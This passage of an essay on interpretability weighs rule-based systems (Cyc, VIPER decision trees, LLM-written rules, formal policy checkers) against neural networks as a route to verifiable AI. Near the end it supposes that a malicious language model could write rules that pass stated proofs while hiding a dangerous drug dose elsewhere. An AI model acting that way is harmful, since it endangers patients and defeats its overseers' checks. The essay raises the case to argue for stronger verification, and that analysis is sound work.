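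Another argument comes from ordinary software. Engineers who need a secure program usually restrict how they write it, rather than writing it freely and looking for a proof afterwards. For example, a program that does one short task for each name on a finite list is certain to stop, while it may be impossible to tell whether an arbitrary program will. Cedar's designers similarly made policies easy to check by leaving features out of the language. Training a neural network has no such restriction, since it can produce any weights that work.

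Some parts of the program could remain unreadable. A chess program can combine an ordinary search through possible moves with a network that scores positions. Engineers would not need to understand the scores to prove that the program never makes an illegal move.

### Names, size and subject matter

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that logic-based systems look easier to understand mainly because people give their parts familiar names. For example, in a small model of cause and effect, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. If someone replaced the names with random strings, the model would work the same, but a reader could no longer tell what it was about. Wentworth argues that finding out whether a part named "tree" represents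 trees is as hard as finding out what a neuron represents.

This objection is stronger for some names than for others. In the benefits office, a clerk enters "student" after looking at an enrollment record, and "refused" causes a letter to go out, so both names are tied to something outside the program. Names in the middle of a chain have no such tie, which is how "significance" in MYCIN could come to mean two different things. A large system that invented its own intermediate concepts would have many such names.

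A commenter under Wentworth's post agrees with the main point but finds the title too strong. A logic-based model that solves a problem with 5 unlabeled parameters is easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can understand either. The commenter expects a logic-based system with general intelligence to have billions of unlabeled nodes and connections, inferred from data.

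*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues that language models are hard to understand because of their subject matter. A model that predicts all kinds of text has to represent nearly everything people write about, so any other design that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would also be hard to understand, at least at first. The 2026 findings that most neurons in some language models have one main job fit this view, because the individual neurons are fairly readable while the whole model is still hard to follow.

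1a3orn also points out that brains consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, and that neural networks soon outperformed programs that specialists had spent years writing for vision, speech and translation. 1a3orn accepts that this doesn't prove intelligence must come from large networks of simple units.

### Forty years of Cyc

The most ambitious attempt to write down general knowledge is Cyc. Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, started it in 1984. Lenat (1995) described Cyc as an expert system that covers all everyday objects and actions. It contains facts that textbooks leave out. For example, half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

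In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) show how Cyc reasons. Someone sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. Cyc can use rules like these:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
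- People smile when something makes them happy.

Cyc concludes that the person is smiling, and it can list every fact and rule it used. But most of its rules are true only by default, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Doubt can build up over a long chain, because if each rule in a hundred-step argument held independently in 99 percent of cases, all of them would hold only about 37 percent of the time.

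Lenat's team kept the number of rules down by generalizing. For example, they wrote a single rule about the whole biological classification to record that no animal belongs to two unrelated species. Writing a separate rule for each pair of species would have taken about 50 million rules for 10,000 kinds of living thing.

Even so, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, according to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). At ten seconds per assertion, reading them all would take one person about 42 years of full-time work, so no one person can review all of Cyc, though people can read any part of it.

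Cyc was also slow to reason with its knowledge. Its language can express almost anything people say, including statements about other statements, and a general theorem prover for such a language is extremely slow. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached Cyc's general prover as a last resort and timed out. The team switched the prover off around 2013. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations. To prove that Cyc never reaches a particular conclusion, a checker would have to rule out every argument these reasoners could build together.

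Liu concludes that the project failed. Lenat had expected Cyc to start learning by reading and doing its own experiments once it contained enough knowledge. He repeatedly predicted that this was close, but it never happened. Cyc did have commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request in ordinary English, and the system would list the reasons for choosing each patient.

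Cyc is good evidence that people cannot reach general intelligence by writing rules at its team's pace of about eight minutes of work per assertion. It is weaker evidence about rules that machines write, because AI agents can work far faster, as they did on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. But no program can check a claim such as "people usually smile when they are happy" the way Lean could check every line of that proof.

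### Does good prediction require a complicated predictor?

People sometimes cite a theorem by Shane Legg as a general reason why capable systems must be hard to understand. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* or more.

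The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it:

1. Write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. If the predictor guesses 0 at the start and then always repeats the last digit, the program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.
2. The predictor is wrong about every digit of this sequence, so it never learns it.
3. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
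4. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity above *n*. The predictor's own complexity therefore can't be much below *n*.

So a very general predictor cannot be a very short program. But this limit applies equally to neural networks and rule bases, and it concerns length rather than readability. A complexity of 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes, or about two lines of text, and XCON's rules were far longer than that. The theorem is also about predictors that must handle every sequence up to some complexity, including those designed to defeat them, and an expert system that advises on antibiotics doesn't have to do that.

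Legg also shows that a single short predictor can learn every sequence that a computer can generate reasonably quickly, which here means reaching the *n*th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once *n* is large enough. After seeing *n* digits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches those digits to predict the next. After 100 digits, this could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. In a reply to Legg, Hibbard points out that this predictor could learn any sequence that our universe can generate, but is too slow to build. The theorem does not settle the dispute, because it is still unknown whether a general predictor can be both simple and fast.

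Legg also showed that once *n* is large enough, probably around 1,000, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. This doesn't rule out proofs of narrower properties, such as that a program containing the predictor never refuses a benefit to anyone who is not a student.

### Must every readable set of rules be weak?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of readable rules describing its behavior on every input. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, but expert systems have historically proved strictly weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that the valuable abilities of language models are the ones that rules cannot capture.

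The appeal to history is the weak point, because the fact that past expert systems were weaker doesn't prove that every possible one must be. Someone using the same reasoning in 1970 would have concluded that no program could beat the world chess champion, because every program until then had been too weak.

Rules can simulate any computer, so someone could write a language model's whole calculation as rules such as "at step 17, multiply these two numbers and add the result to the total". The rules would be exactly as capable as the model, and anyone could read each one, but they would not help people understand it. The claim that rules are weaker can therefore be true only of rule sets that are short enough, or meaningful enough, for people to understand as a whole.

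Cheng gives a further reason to expect systems built from checkable rules to be weak. In an old Chinese story, the cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the thickness of the blade, the gap between the bones and much else, and each of these affects the others continuously. Cheng argues that separate if-then rules cannot capture this even in principle. But computers already represent such quantities with a limited number of digits, and a rule can contain a formula that combines them. A more convincing version of the argument is that a skill like Ding's might need more rules than anyone could follow. If so, whether checkable rules are enough will depend on the task, and experiments can help find out.

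Cheng also recommends limiting what language models can do, for example through permission controls, instead of relying on training them to behave well. That advice resembles using guards and doesn't depend on the proof.

### Copying a network into a tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tested how large a readable copy of a neural network has to be. They trained networks on simple control tasks, then trained decision trees to imitate them. Their method, VIPER, lets a tree act, records what the network would have done in each situation, and uses the growing set of examples to train the next tree. It gives the most weight to situations in which a wrong action would hurt performance the most.

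| Task | Nodes in the tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Play a simplified version of the game Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Play Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Make a simulated animal run | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 |

The trees matched the networks on the three easier tasks and came within about 4 percent on the hardest. In simplified Pong, the player has to keep a ball from getting past a paddle. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree to handle this case. The solver then proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball keeps a certain minimum vertical speed. Each check took less than five seconds.

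The original network did not make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether it made others. The tree played worse at first, but it was the one they could repair and then prove correct.

Anyone can study a tree with 31 nodes, but few people would find a strategy in one with 9,757. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that a program can always list the conditions under which a VIPER tree takes a given action, but that people cannot do a deep tree's calculations themselves.

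The tasks were also far simpler than using language. Even the Atari tree received only seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than the screen image. Checking the tree would not catch mistakes in extracting those numbers from the image.

### Rules that language models write or reveal

Language models can now write rules for tasks that involve text. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (October 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program in which a language model writes rules for sorting cases into classes. On tables of data, CLIPPER was consistently better than or competitive with SLIPPER, an older rule-learning program. On text it won by large margins, partly because a language model can write its own tests instead of choosing from a fixed list of attributes. These results show that language models write better rules than older methods do, but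 the rules may not be able to do everything the language model can.

Developers who don't need proofs still have a reason to work this way, because it costs less. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) call a language model once to write decision code, instead of calling it for every case. The code gives the same answer whenever it runs on the same data. Statistical tests filter out rules that apply to too few cases or whose success could be due to chance.

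These tests need cases with known outcomes. Without such cases, specialists have to judge the rules. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that queries a language model about a subject and turns the answers into facts and rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, for an expert to validate. The resulting expert systems ran without errors, but this does not show that their rules are correct, because a rule with the wrong drug dose would also run.

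*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an existing model's behavior a few rules can capture. It studied language models that developers might use to answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and extracted rules whose variables were named in ordinary words. Across six tasks, rules with one variable matched an average of 76.7 percent of the model's decisions, and rules with 16 variables matched 88.8 percent.

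That is a lot for so few variables, but about one decision in nine still differed. So a proof about the rules would not apply to the original model. Developers could avoid this by using the rules in place of the model, as Gao and colleagues also tried. But another trained model then has to read each text and set the variables, so the rules, like guards, depend on a part that nobody has checked.

### Translating policies into logic

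Organizations already have many rules in ordinary language, so another approach is to have a language model translate them for a solver. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes how to train a small open model to turn policy documents into formulas for the solver Z3, which can then check a chatbot's answers against the policy. A larger model produces the training examples, so no one has to write them by hand, but the small model could learn the larger model's mistakes.

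Such misunderstandings are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, reports on translations into LTL, a formal language for describing the order of events, and PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems.

| Language | Translations with correct grammar | Translations with correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | over 90% | 44% to 86%, depending on how the system resolves ambiguity |
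| PDDL | 96% | 25% to 34% |

A solver rejects formulas with bad grammar but cannot detect ones with the wrong meaning. A language model might translate "the office refuses only students" as "if someone is a student, refuse them". Both statements are easy to write in logic, but the second would require the office to refuse every student, including those with children.

Some policies are too vague to translate directly into a program. *interwhen* (2026), which describes a system that turns policies into checking programs, gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". Someone has to decide what these mean before a program can check whether they are followed.

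### Checking rules that nobody has read

If language models write hundreds of thousands of rules, people will not read them all, but they may not need to. A proof about the antibiotics adviser's tetracycline recommendations holds even if no one can explain its other recommendations, so a rule base can be checkable even when it is too large to read. A rule base can also be readable but not checkable. People could read every rule in the NASA backpack program, but the rules did not determine which of them would fire first.

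*Position* (2026), an August paper on certified correctness, argues that a language model can safely propose answers if a sound checker, such as Lean or Z3, has to approve each one. If the checker is another trained model, it will sometimes approve wrong answers, so correctness is no longer guaranteed. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies the same principle to software. AI agents can search for proofs by any method because a verifier checks each one, but the translation of the program and its specification into the verifier's language may still be wrong.

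A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state. A careless or malicious language model could write an adviser that never recommends tetracycline for young children but recommends a dangerous dose of some other drug. The more the checkers doubt the author's motives, the more properties they need to prove, because they can't assume that the remaining rules are sensible.

Tools can help people check whether rules do what they intended. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain access policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. The paper's tool, PolicySummarizer, works out exactly which requests a policy allows. A language model then writes a simpler description of those requests, and the tool measures how closely the description matches the exact set. If the match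 is too poor, the tool shows the exact version instead. When people used the tool to review policy changes, their accuracy on the hardest part of the task rose from 39 to 93 percent.
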